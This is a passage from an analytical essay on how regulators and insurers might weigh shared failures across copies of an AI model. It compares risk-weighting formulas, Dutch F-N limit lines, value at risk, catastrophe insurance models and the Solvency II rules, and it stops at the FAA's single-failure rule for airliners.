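REU = u(x) + r(p)[u(y) − u(x)]

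Here u is the utility of an outcome, and r measures the decision maker's attitude to risk, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The gamble is worth at least u(x), and r(p) is the weight given to the extra utility of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 0.25. For Sunstein's hazard with a 50% chance of 400 deaths, if each death has a utility of −1, the value is −400 + 0.25 × 400 = −300. With this r, the formula always gives the average utility of the worse outcome when the gamble is run twice.

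The table shows how bad each hazard is compared with the certain loss of 200 people.

| Hazard | Expected deaths only | γ = 1.2 | γ = 2 | Buchak, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 1 | about 16 | 1,000,000 | about 2 |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 1 | 1.15 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 200 deaths for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three ways of adding weight support Sunstein's priorities, but they differ enormously on how much more to spend. The power formula's penalty for large tolls has no upper limit. Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² can at most double the expected toll, because the extra weight depends on how unlucky an outcome is, not on how many people die. Over a year, it counts 365 expected deaths as about 730 in the all-or-none model and about 376 in the independent model.

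Buchak's theory rejects Harsanyi's second assumption, that society should rank risky prospects by expected utility. Its defenders think a reasonable person may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as their average. Harsanyi's proof doesn't refute this, because it assumes expected utility. But the decision maker still has to choose r, just as the power formula requires a choice of γ, and the surveys are too inconsistent to settle either choice.

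In practice, people have chosen the weight by intuition. Rheinberger and Treich describe the judge Richard Posner's estimate that preventing human extinction in 2100 would be worth $336 quadrillion. He multiplied a population of 12 billion by $28 million per life, a value he deliberately set high to reflect the horror of extinction. In Lathrop's example, consultants found that a proposed gas terminal at Oxnard, California, would be very safe, although the worst credible accident could kill 70,000 people. The political debate focused on the 70,000, and the developers had to plan for a remote site instead. Lathrop thinks this habit of judging severe outcomes without regard to their probability is perhaps the most serious gap between the technical and public views of risk.

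### Limits on the frequency of large accidents

Regulators of hazardous industry have a tool that takes account of both the size of an accident and its probability. An F-N curve shows, for every number N, the expected yearly frequency F(N) of accidents that kill N or more people. Engineers usually draw it with logarithmic scales on both axes, because the numbers cover such a wide range. A regulator can then draw a limit line on the same graph and require the curve to stay below it at every N:

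F(N) ≤ C/N^α

The constant C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α determines how steeply the line falls. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls a line with α = 1 risk-neutral, because accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and a line with α = 2 risk-averse, because such accidents must be 100 times rarer. A risk-neutral line allows accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths to contribute as much to expected deaths as accidents with 10 to 100, while a risk-averse line allows them to contribute only a tenth as much.

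The Dutch criterion for industrial sites has C = 0.001 and α = 2:

| Deaths in one accident | Permitted frequency per site | Deaths × frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | one in 100,000 years | 0.0001 a year |
| 100 or more | one in 10 million years | 0.00001 a year |
| 1,000 or more | one in a billion years | 0.000001 a year |

The line starts at ten deaths because Dutch law defines this kind of risk by accidents that kill at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people. According to *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, by Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, the government first developed the line for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all major hazardous sites. A separate rule keeps new homes and schools out of any area where a person who was always present would have more than a one-in-a-million chance a year of dying in an accident.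 Jonkman and colleagues explain that this individual limit can't prevent disasters by itself, since one explosion can reach far beyond the area where individual risk is high.

Both rules would matter for AI. If each failure killed one user, a user's yearly chance of dying would be about one in 2,700 under both the independent and all-or-none models, far above the individual limit. Only the all-or-none model would exceed the F-N line. In that model, the yearly chance of an accident killing ten or more people is one in 2,700, which is 36 times the permitted frequency. For accidents that kill a million people, the line permits one in a thousand trillion years, and the model exceeds that frequency more than 300 billion times over. The independent model passes because no accident kills more than one person, even though 365 people die a year, so an F-N line can't replace a limit on average harm.

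The independent model passes only if the regulator treats each failure as a separate accident. If all the deaths in a day counted as one accident, the model would exceed the line at ten deaths by a factor of four, because unconnected failures would occasionally fall on the same day. For the unknown-rate model, one flaw would count as a long series of accidents with about 100 deaths each if the regulator counted by day, but as a single accident with up to 36,500 deaths if the regulator counted by cause. Under a rule about shared failure, the regulator would have to count by cause, so investigators would need to be able to trace each death to a fault.

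The figure of 0.001 also depends on sites failing independently, as TU Delft's derivation of such lines shows. It starts from a limit on deaths across the whole country, which the Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed:

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

In this formula N is the number of deaths in a year, E(N) is its mean and σ(N) is its standard deviation. The committee suggested k = 3. The factor β ranges from 0.01 for living near a factory to 100 for mountain climbing, and is larger for risks that people take voluntarily or benefit from. For rare accidents the standard deviation is much larger than the mean. If m independent sites share the national allowance, the line for each site must have C = [100β/(k√m)]². With 1,000 sites, k = 3 and β = 0.03, C is 0.001, the Dutch constant.

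The formula contains √m because the variances of independent sites add up, so 1,000 sites have a standard deviation only about 32 times that of one site. If all 1,000 sites failed together, the standard deviation would be 1,000 times that of one site. The √m would become m, and C would have to fall from 0.001 to 0.000001. A limit that suits 1,000 independent factories would be 1,000 times too lenient for 1,000 factories run by copies of a model with a shared fault.

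Even the Netherlands does not apply its industrial line to everything. Jongejan notes that Dutch cost-benefit studies of flood defences count deaths in simple proportion to their number, while the industrial criterion gives large accidents extra weight. Using the industrial line's slope, Jonkman and colleagues estimated the value of C that would just permit the existing flood risk in each part of the country. In the eight worst areas it was between 27 and 150, at least 27,000 times the industrial figure. A higher cost of protection could justify some of that difference, and Jongejan argues that limits ought to vary with the cost of reducing risk. But it is hard to claim that the industrial line reflects a fixed national attitude to catastrophe.

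Very low limits are also hard to check. Jonkman and colleagues report that estimates of where an industrial site's risk falls below a given level could vary by orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the engineer's judgement. The Dutch government responded by prescribing a single risk model, which makes the estimates comparable but not necessarily accurate.

### Measures of the worst years

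To decide how much money to hold, insurers and banks use two other measures that focus on the worst outcomes. Value at risk is the amount that a year's losses have only a small, stated probability of exceeding. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of years.

For example, a model might harm ten people in 95 of 100 equally likely years, 100 people in four and 10,000 people in one. At 5%, the value at risk is ten, because only five years in 100 are worse. The expected shortfall is the average harm in those five years, (4 × 100 + 10,000)/5, or 2,080. If the worst year harmed a million people instead, the value at risk would still be ten, but the expected shortfall would be 200,080.

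This weakness in value at risk matters a great deal for shared failures. The next table applies both measures to the three models, using the worst year in 200. It also includes the Dutch committee's measure, which is the mean plus three standard deviations.

| Model | Mean harms a year | Value at risk | Expected shortfall | Mean plus three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 365 | about 415 | about 420 | about 420 |
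| Unknown rate | 365 | about 36,500 | about 36,700 | about 11,300 |
| All-or-none | 365 | 0 | 73,000 | about 57,700 |

Value at risk makes the all-or-none model look perfectly safe, because its disaster happens less than once in 200 years. A developer could therefore meet a value-at-risk limit by making its model's failures rarer and larger.

Expected shortfall avoids that mistake, but once a disaster is rarer than the stated fraction of years, only its expected toll affects the result. A one-in-1,000 chance of 200,000 deaths and Sunstein's one-in-a-million chance of 200 million both have an expected shortfall of 40,000 for the worst year in 200. A regulator who considers the larger disaster worse would need a smaller fraction or a different measure.

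Adding three standard deviations to the mean can give absurd results. Suppose one option is certain to lose 100 people, and another is a gamble with a 90% chance of losing all 100 and a 10% chance of losing nobody. The certain loss scores 100, since its standard deviation is zero. The gamble has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30, so it scores 180 and counts as worse, even though it might save everyone. The problem is small for rare accidents, which are the committee's concern, but it shows that penalising variation is not always the same as penalising harm.

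### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

A case with two people is enough to show why Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, found that fairness conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Let them have independent chances p₁ and p₂ of dying, and let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be society's utility if nobody, one person or both people die. The expected utility is:

u(0) + (p₁ + p₂)[u(1) − u(0)] + p₁p₂[u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]

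If the expected number of deaths, p₁ + p₂, stays constant while the two chances become more equal, only p₁p₂ changes. This is the chance that both people die, and it is greatest when p₁ = p₂. So if a society prefers equal chances, the last bracket must be positive. That means the society prefers a 50% chance of two deaths and a 50% chance of none over one certain death, which is catastrophe acceptance.

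Keeney's assumption of independence matters because it makes the chance that both people die p₁p₂. Without that assumption, the formula uses the actual chance that both die, q, instead of p₁p₂. A regulator can then reduce q while keeping the two people's individual chances of dying equal. For example, if each person has a 10% chance of dying, the chance that both die is 10% if one fault decides both cases and 1% if their risks are independent.

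A regulator can also value fairness separately from the number of deaths. Keeney's result applies to societies whose utility depends only on that number. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) later presented a model that includes the number of deaths, how fair the risks were beforehand and how fair the result was. The Dutch pair of limits, one for individuals and one for large accidents, achieves something similar with less mathematics.

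The conflict can still arise for AI when a developer reduces the size of a disaster by exposing fewer people to it. In a staged release, a small share of users try the new version first, so a bad fault harms thousands of people instead of millions. Those early users bear a risk that everyone else avoids. Choosing them by lottery would give everyone the same chance of being chosen, but some people would still bear the risk for the rest.

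### Judging the final outcome

Economists who think fairness depends on how people's lives actually turn out have another objection to penalising shared failure. These economists, who take an ex post view, first judge how well everyone fares in each possible outcome and then average over the outcomes. Those who take an ex ante view instead consider each person's chances beforehand.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues for a particular ex post measure, the expected "equally distributed equivalent". This equivalent is the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the unequal distribution that people actually get. For welfare levels u₁ to uₙ, a standard formula is:

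e = φ⁻¹([φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)]/n)

The function φ is concave, so it gives more weight to people who are badly off. If φ is a square root, with being alive counted as 1 and being dead as 0, then in the coin example where both people live or both die, e is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, with an average of ½. If exactly one person dies whichever way the coin lands, e is (½)², or ¼, each time. The shared fate therefore scores higher on Fleurbaey's measure. With a million users and the same square root, the independent model's deaths count as about twice as bad as the all-or-none model's, because almost everyone else is fine when someone dies under the independent model.

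Fleurbaey defends this with a condition on cases where people end up as well off as each other, whatever the outcome. Society is then like one person taking a gamble, and should accept it if everyone expects to benefit. A rule that puts avoiding catastrophe above everything else breaks this condition. Fleurbaey suggests that such a rule appeals to people only when they worry that a disaster in one generation will endanger the next, and replies that those future people should already be included in the calculation. This is an objection only to the value judgement behind penalising bunched harm, not to the factual reason for it.

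An ex post view, which judges final outcomes, doesn't have to favour shared fates. Rheinberger and Treich describe an ex post formula by the economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber that multiplies people's results together instead of averaging them. It can be catastrophe averse or catastrophe accepting, depending on the sign of one parameter. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) find in *Evaluating life or death prospects* that when the only possible outcomes are life and death, there are more ways to respect both ex ante and ex post aims than in the general case.

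In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) argues that the preferable spread of harm depends on the kind of harm. Suppose, for example, that one food has a one-in-three chance of killing all three people who eat it and otherwise kills no one, while another always kills exactly one of the three. An official who can afford to regulate only one food might choose the first, to avoid a catastrophe. But if the harm is ruinous medical bills instead of death, the official might worry more about the second, which always leaves one person much poorer than the others. For AI models, regulators could likewise set a strict limit on shared failures that kill people and a looser one on shared failures that cost them money.

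### Verdicts that change with the grouping

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that F-N lines can produce unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. The decisions can be unreasonable because they depend only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line or exceeds it by most.

Suppose the only possible accident at plant A would kill 1,000 people, with a yearly chance of 1.1 in a billion. That is just above the Dutch line, so the plant fails. Plant B could have accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and its curve is at 90% of the limit for each toll, so it passes. Yet plant B has about 90 times as many expected deaths. The line also gives the wrong answer for a regulator who squares each death toll to give large accidents more weight, because plant B's total is still more than twice plant A's.

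Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the inconsistency with a limit line of 1/N. One system has an accident that kills ten people once every ten years on average, and another has an accident that kills 100 people once every 100 years. Each is exactly at its limit. Two systems together should have twice the limit of one, or 2/N. The pair has 0.11 accidents a year that kill ten or more people, and the limit is 0.2. So two systems that only just pass separately pass easily when a regulator assesses them together. If each accident were 50% more frequent, both systems would fail separately but still pass as a pair. A developer with two failing models might therefore get them approved by submitting them as one product.

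Other measures that count the spread of harm share this problem. Suppose two independent models each have a 4% chance of harming 1,000 people in a year. At the 5% level, each model's value at risk is zero, but the pair's is 1,000, because there is a 7.8% chance that at least one of them fails. With Buchak's formula and r(p) = p², the independent model's yearly total is about 376 deaths if the regulator assesses the whole year at once, but about 556 if it assesses each day and adds up the results. The all-or-none model's total is about 730 either way. The penalty for independent risks shrinks as more of them are assessed together, but the penalty for a shared failure remains.

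Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a limit on expected disutility, or average harm. The regulator multiplies the frequency of each possible accident by a measure of how bad it would be, such as d^γ, and adds up the results. The total for two systems is then the sum of their separate totals, so grouping them makes no difference. The regulator can still be catastrophe averse by choosing a γ above 1. Rheinberger and Treich also criticize limit lines and similar standards for lacking a good theoretical foundation. The drawback of the alternative is that the regulator has to choose γ openly, whereas much the same choice is implicit in the slope of a line.

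Defenders of F-N lines can reply that officials do not have to follow them mechanically. According to TU Delft, the Dutch line is a reference for a broader assessment. Authorities must justify letting a site exceed it and also justify accepting the risk from a site that stays below it. This discretion deals with cases like plants A and B if officials look at the whole curve. It works less well for a rule meant to bind a developer who wants to release a model and a government that wants the economic benefits.

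Adding up separate totals is correct only if the systems don't fail together. Jonkman and colleagues obtained a national F-N curve for Dutch floods by adding the curves for individual areas, which assumes as a first approximation that no two areas flood in the same event. But in the 1953 flood, about 140 dikes failed across roughly ten of today's areas. A regulator who assessed AI models one at a time would make the same error if several of them shared a fault.

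## The case for requiring that shared losses can be insured

A developer whose model harms one person a day can usually pay the claims out of revenue. If a million people claim in the same week, that developer may go bankrupt and leave most of them with nothing. A regulator could therefore require the developer to show, before release, who would pay if every copy failed at once.

Investors in other industries have insisted on insurance. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, electric utilities would not invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their possible losses, and financiers will not lease aircraft to airlines without adequate cover. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes a law requiring each of the few frontier AI companies to buy around $2 billion or more of liability cover for specific catastrophes, including some that ordinary policies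 exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. They would have to buy it from a highly rated outside insurer, because a subsidiary that insured only its parent company would do little to correct the parent's overconfidence. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

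Requiring that shared losses be insurable would account for shared failures without asking officials to decide how much worse one large disaster is than many small accidents. An insurer has to hold capital to get through its worst years, and investors expect a return on that capital. The more a model's failures coincide, the more capital the insurer needs and the more it charges.

### How a catastrophe model works

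Insurers can price car insurance from past claims because accidents are so common. But they can learn little from 20 years of claims about a hurricane that comes once in 200 years, so for disasters they use catastrophe models, which simulate events that may never have happened.

A catastrophe model has four parts. The catalogue lists thousands of possible events and gives each an estimated yearly frequency. In a hurricane catalogue, each storm has a path and a wind speed. The exposure data describe what the insurer covers, such as the location and value of every building. Damage functions estimate how much of each building's value an event destroys, such as the share a wooden house loses at a given wind speed. The policy terms determine how much of the damage the insurer pays. The policyholder pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible, and a limit caps the insurer's payment.

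In a simple model with invented figures, an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI agents. Each policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $500,000 limit.

| Simulated event | Yearly frequency | Companies hit | Damage to each | Insurer pays each | Insurer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model goes offline for two days | 0.1 | 400 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $20 million |
| A faulty update corrupts records | 0.02 | 400 | $300,000 | $250,000 | $100 million |
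| An attack empties company accounts | 0.004 | 800 | $2 million | $500,000 | $400 million |

Let λᵢ be the frequency of event i and Lᵢ its cost to the insurer. The average annual loss is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its cost:

λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃ = 0.1 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 + 0.004 × 400 = $5.6 million

The exceedance curve shows the chance that a loss of at least a given size occurs in a year. If events occur independently, this chance is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the combined frequency of all events of that size or larger. Here the chance is 11.7% for a loss of at least $20 million, 2.4% for $100 million and 0.4% for $400 million. An F-N curve is built the same way, with deaths in place of dollars.

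The insurer's curve understates the harm to everyone else because it shows losses after policy terms apply. The attack does $1.6 billion of damage, but the policy limits leave the companies to bear three-quarters of it. A regulator who used catastrophe models to judge a release would need the losses before those terms apply.

### Adapting the models to cyber risk

Hurricane models use location to estimate which buildings are likely to be damaged together. Computer failures do not follow location in this way, because companies on different continents can fail at the same moment if they share a supplier, as many did when CrowdStrike sent out its faulty update. Modellers of cyber risk therefore record which cloud services and software insurers' clients use. They list possible events, such as a long outage at a cloud company, and treat every client who depends on that company as exposed. The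 insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have built such scenarios and estimated insurers' losses in them.

The same method could work for AI models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers, and three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on. But nobody systematically tracks which agents rely on which providers, tools and data sources, so the exposure data do not exist yet. Many application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, which reduces the losses from an outage. A backup helps much less when the first model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

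The damage is also harder to estimate. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that a hurricane's cost rises with something measurable, such as wind speed, whereas a fault in an AI model has no obvious scale of severity. According to Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns in a white paper that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across many industries and countries, without the boundaries in place and time that make natural disasters easier to model.

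### What shared losses do to the price

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of making a $1 million claim. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, the number is usually close to ten, and the one-in-200-year loss is about $19 million. If a single fault causes all the claims together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so the one-in-200-year loss is $1 billion.

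Suppose the insurer must hold enough capital to cover the one-in-200-year loss beyond the $10 million it expects to pay, and that investors want 10% a year on that capital. Ignoring office costs and profit, the total premium is:

Premium = mean loss + 10% × (one-in-200-year loss − mean loss)

The middle row of the next table adds a case in which a shared fault has a 1% chance of striking each year but reaches only 100 of the 1,000 companies. Independent claims make up the rest of the $10 million mean.

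| How the claims are linked | Mean loss | One-in-200-year loss | Capital | Total premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $10 million | about $19 million | $9 million | about $11 million |
| One fault can hit 100 companies | $10 million | about $108 million | $98 million | about $20 million |
| One fault hits all 1,000 | $10 million | $1 billion | $990 million | about $109 million |

Each company pays about $11,000 for insurance when claims are independent and $109,000 when they are fully shared, although its own chance of a loss is the same. Even a fault that can affect only a tenth of the companies nearly doubles the price.

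Selling more policies lowers the cost of capital only for independent claims. For those claims, increasing the number of policyholders from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the cost from 9% of the mean loss to less than 1%. If all the claims are shared, the cost of capital stays at nearly ten times the mean loss, however many companies buy policies.

Someone who judges models by their average harm would object that the extra $98 million is not harm. Suppose the AI agents earn these 1,000 companies an extra $50 million a year. After $10 million of expected losses, the release is worth $40 million, yet a $109 million premium would prevent it. An insurer could reply that someone must keep $990 million available all year instead of earning a return on it elsewhere. But the cost of bearing a risk also depends on how many people share it. A $1 billion loss would ruin many insurers but cost each person in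 the United States only about $3. That is an argument for having the public carry part of the risk, and it means a high private premium does not prove that a release would be bad for society.

### The Solvency II standard

The one-in-200-year figure comes from Solvency II, the rules that have governed insurers' capital in the European Union since 2016. An insurer must hold enough capital that the chance of losing all of it within a year is no more than 0.5%. This value-at-risk limit covers the insurer's whole business, including its investments. An insurer can calculate the required capital with a standard formula, or with its own model if the supervisor approves it.

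The standard formula explicitly allows for correlation. It works out the capital C that each category of risk would need by itself, and then combines them. For two categories with correlation ρ:

Total capital = √(C₁² + C₂² + 2ρC₁C₂)

If two categories each need €100 million of capital, the total is €141 million when the correlation ρ is 0, €158 million when it is 0.25 and €200 million when it is 1. The formula sets ρ at 0, 0.25 or 0.5 between the main categories. An insurer that sells many kinds of policy therefore needs much less capital than separate insurers would need in total, as long as the policies do not all produce claims in the same year.

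A fault shared by copies of an AI model could lead to claims on several kinds of insurance policy at once. For example, the copies might leak a hospital's records, give a law firm false citations and injure a factory worker. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. They have not priced it, and many do not know how much they have.

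The standard is a value-at-risk limit, so it ignores disasters rarer than one year in 200. In the small catalogue above, the one-in-200-year total is about $120 million because the $400 million attack is slightly too rare to count. An insurer that covered only the all-or-none model would need no capital for that model's disaster. Switzerland's solvency test would require some capital, because it uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

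### What insurers covered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions, using public documents up to May 2026. They found no clear public position for 969 of the 1,430 combinations. In the remaining 461, insurers said they covered the threat in 243, excluded it in 91, and used wording that left the matter open in 127. They treat the 243 as an upper limit because they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, and the contract may cover less.

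They then applied six tests of whether a risk is insurable, adapted from Baruch Berliner's 1982 criteria. The table shows the results for a model's false statements and for dependence on a few widely used models.

| Test | False statements | Failure of a widely used model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate how likely and how severe they are | Met | Partly met |
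| Losses are independent | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Not met |
| Buyers can afford a premium that covers the risk | Met | Not met |
| The policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose | Met | Met |

None of the 26 products covered the combined losses that one failed model could cause across many companies. Leung and colleagues consider this the only truly new insurability problem among the threats they studied. But their rating for false statements may be too generous, because two law firms that ask the same model about the same case could get the same invented citation. Their claims would be independent only if their questions were different enough.

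Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company, but cannot easily price a mistake by an AI provider that hits thousands of companies at once, as Leung and colleagues report. One loss of $500 million costs an insurer as much as 10,000 losses of $50,000. But the insurer can cap the single loss with a limit in one contract, whereas small limits on 10,000 contracts can still add up to an enormous total. In November 2026, Aon was still warning about failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

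Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion, which Leung and colleagues found would exclude 39 of their 55 threats. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers have submitted. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help underwriters price AI risks, said that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it. Insurance brokers, who make money by arranging cover, have objected. In Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said that a broad exclusion could cause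 "real confusion and uncertainty".

A smaller group of insurers sells cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a specialist firm, launched a liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million, which is one-fortieth of the $2 billion that Trout would require. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that, for now, policies for businesses that use AI should exclude losses from failures at the model provider.

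Such an exclusion can be hard to apply. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, an investigator may need detailed logs to tell whether the model or the customer's software was at fault. Insurers and customers could also disagree about whether thousands of similar errors count as one event or many, which can determine how much the policy pays. Billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the attacks on the World Trade Center's two towers counted as one event or two.

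A strict insurance requirement might block every frontier release at present. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. The premium for typical cyber policies is 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much beyond $500 million. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that insurers' retreat could slow AI adoption and proposes four policy measures to help a market develop.

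### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Insurers have almost no claims to learn from. Leung and colleagues found no AI insurance product with a published record of how its claims had developed, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling their policies for less than two years. The risks insurers cover also bear little relation to the incidents so far. A companion study by Leung and colleagues examined 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents and found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. Yet seven products covered drift, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

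Small disagreements about probability can also change the premium greatly. For the 1,000 companies whose claims are fully shared, an underwriter who puts the yearly chance of the shared failure at 0.6% would calculate a one-in-200-year loss of $1 billion and a premium of about $105 million. Another who puts it at 0.4% would find the failure too rare to affect the required capital, and could charge as little as the mean loss of $4 million. It would take many centuries of claims to show which underwriter was right.

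*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers rely on tests instead of past claims. They would multiply the estimated cost of a failure by its probability and the amount of use, then adjust the result for the type of system and the industry. Deliberate attacks on the system would help estimate how severe a failure could be, and trials under realistic conditions would show how often failures happen. Insurers would then add a charge for shared losses. This charge matters most for a rule about copies failing together, but the proposal acknowledges that it is the most uncertain part of the calculation and the part that traditional methods help least with.

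Trout reviewed how insurers priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and concludes that they do fairly well with dangers they have thought about, even when they have little data. Nuclear insurers, for example, employ their own engineers and inspect plants regularly. Insurers did badly with dangers they had not considered, such as terrorism before September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. Requiring insurance might therefore help simply by making someone list the ways in which all the copies could fail together. But a reactor can run for decades with the same basic design, while developers replace AI models within months, so an inspector's knowledge of AI would go out of date much faster.

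### When the damage exceeds what anyone can pay

A company can't pay more than it owns, so legal liability gives it little reason to fear a disaster larger than the one that would bankrupt it. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, each failure kills one person, and the developer must pay $8 million for each death. The independent model costs the developer about $2.9 billion a year. The all-or-none model kills as many people on average, but its disaster would create $8 trillion in claims, and the developer could pay only $50 billion of that. The disaster has about a one in 2,700 chance of happening each year, so the developer's expected payment is about $18 million a year. A developer guided only by expected payments would much prefer the model whose copies all fail together.

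Insurance can't close a gap of that size. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. All US property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, which would pay less than a seventh of the $8 trillion, and a $2 billion policy would cover one four-thousandth.

Trout's case for compulsory insurance does not depend on paying every victim in full, because an insurer with $2 billion at stake would have its own reasons to inspect the developer and demand safeguards. Precautions against moderate catastrophes might also prevent some larger ones. But the insurer's incentive may be weak for very rare failures, because its expected payout on the all-or-none model would be only about $730,000 a year, too little to justify much spending on inspections. An insurer that feared for its own survival might spend more, and Trout was told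 that policies with limits above about $100 million receive far more attention than smaller ones.

Insurance can also make developers less careful, because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. In studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites, cover for frequent, small releases sometimes seems to have increased the harm, while cover for catastrophic ones, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced it. If that pattern holds for AI, it supports limiting compulsory insurance to catastrophes, as Trout proposes.

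Insurance can't cover some harms. Money can support a dead person's family but can't compensate the person who died, and nobody could collect on a policy against human extinction. Insurers also pay only when a policyholder has suffered a covered loss or owes someone damages. According to Bolivar, contracts often limit what AI vendors owe their customers, so a developer could appear cheap to insure because its customers bear the losses. The independent model, which kills 365 people a year, would be easy to insure if the developer could afford about $3 billion in premiums. A regulator would still need a separate limit on average harm.

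### Pools, catastrophe bonds and public backstops

Frontier developers could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Operators of American nuclear plants did this when they formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to watch each other and share safety research. They also understand the technology better than an outside insurer would.

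How much a mutual insurer saves its members depends on how different their models are. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. To cover one-in-200-year losses separately, each would need $10 billion, or $50 billion in total. If their disasters are independent, a mutual needs only $10 billion, because two disasters in the same year would happen less than once in 200 years on average. If one attack can defeat all five models, the mutual needs $50 billion, as much as the members would need separately.

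Catastrophe bonds bring in money from other investors, who put up the full sum in advance and receive high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. A trust holds the money, so victims do not have to worry that the insurer will run out of funds. The bonds are expensive and provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance. Nobody has agreed on what should trigger payment from a bond covering AI. A bond that paid out when a model was offline for 24 hours would pay nothing if the model kept running and gave dangerous medical advice. Investors also know less about a model's weaknesses than its developer does, and would charge extra for that uncertainty.

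Only governments have enough money to cover the largest losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million after an American nuclear accident, and the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the government as the third layer and suggests a similar arrangement for AI. It cites the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted building projects and grounded airlines until the federal government stepped in. It argues that a government that will end up paying anyway should agree the terms in advance and demand premiums and safety measures in return.

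A promise of public money could also encourage recklessness. The federal terrorism programme that followed the attacks is a subsidy, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that it made policyholders less careful. Leung and colleagues compare six possible arrangements for shared AI losses and judge that a public backstop carries the most moral hazard. They also expect it to come last, because no shared AI failure has yet been costly enough to force governments to act. A government that did offer a backstop would have to decide what to charge, with no better record of past failures than private insurers have. But it might have the results of classified tests, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests giving insurers summary scores from them.

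## The case for limiting how far one fault can reach

Insurers cannot price a shared failure reliably without knowing its probability, and a regulator who uses an average or an F-N curve needs that probability too. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have long dealt with failures too rare to measure. They estimate the probability where they can, but they also regulate how a system is built, so that a single fault cannot cause a disaster even if the estimate is wrong. For AI, this approach would limit how many people a fault in one model can harm before something outside the model stops it.

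### The single-failure rule for airliners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves airliner designs under regulation 25.1309, and the European Union has a closely matching rule with the same number. Both are strictest about catastrophic failures, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure.

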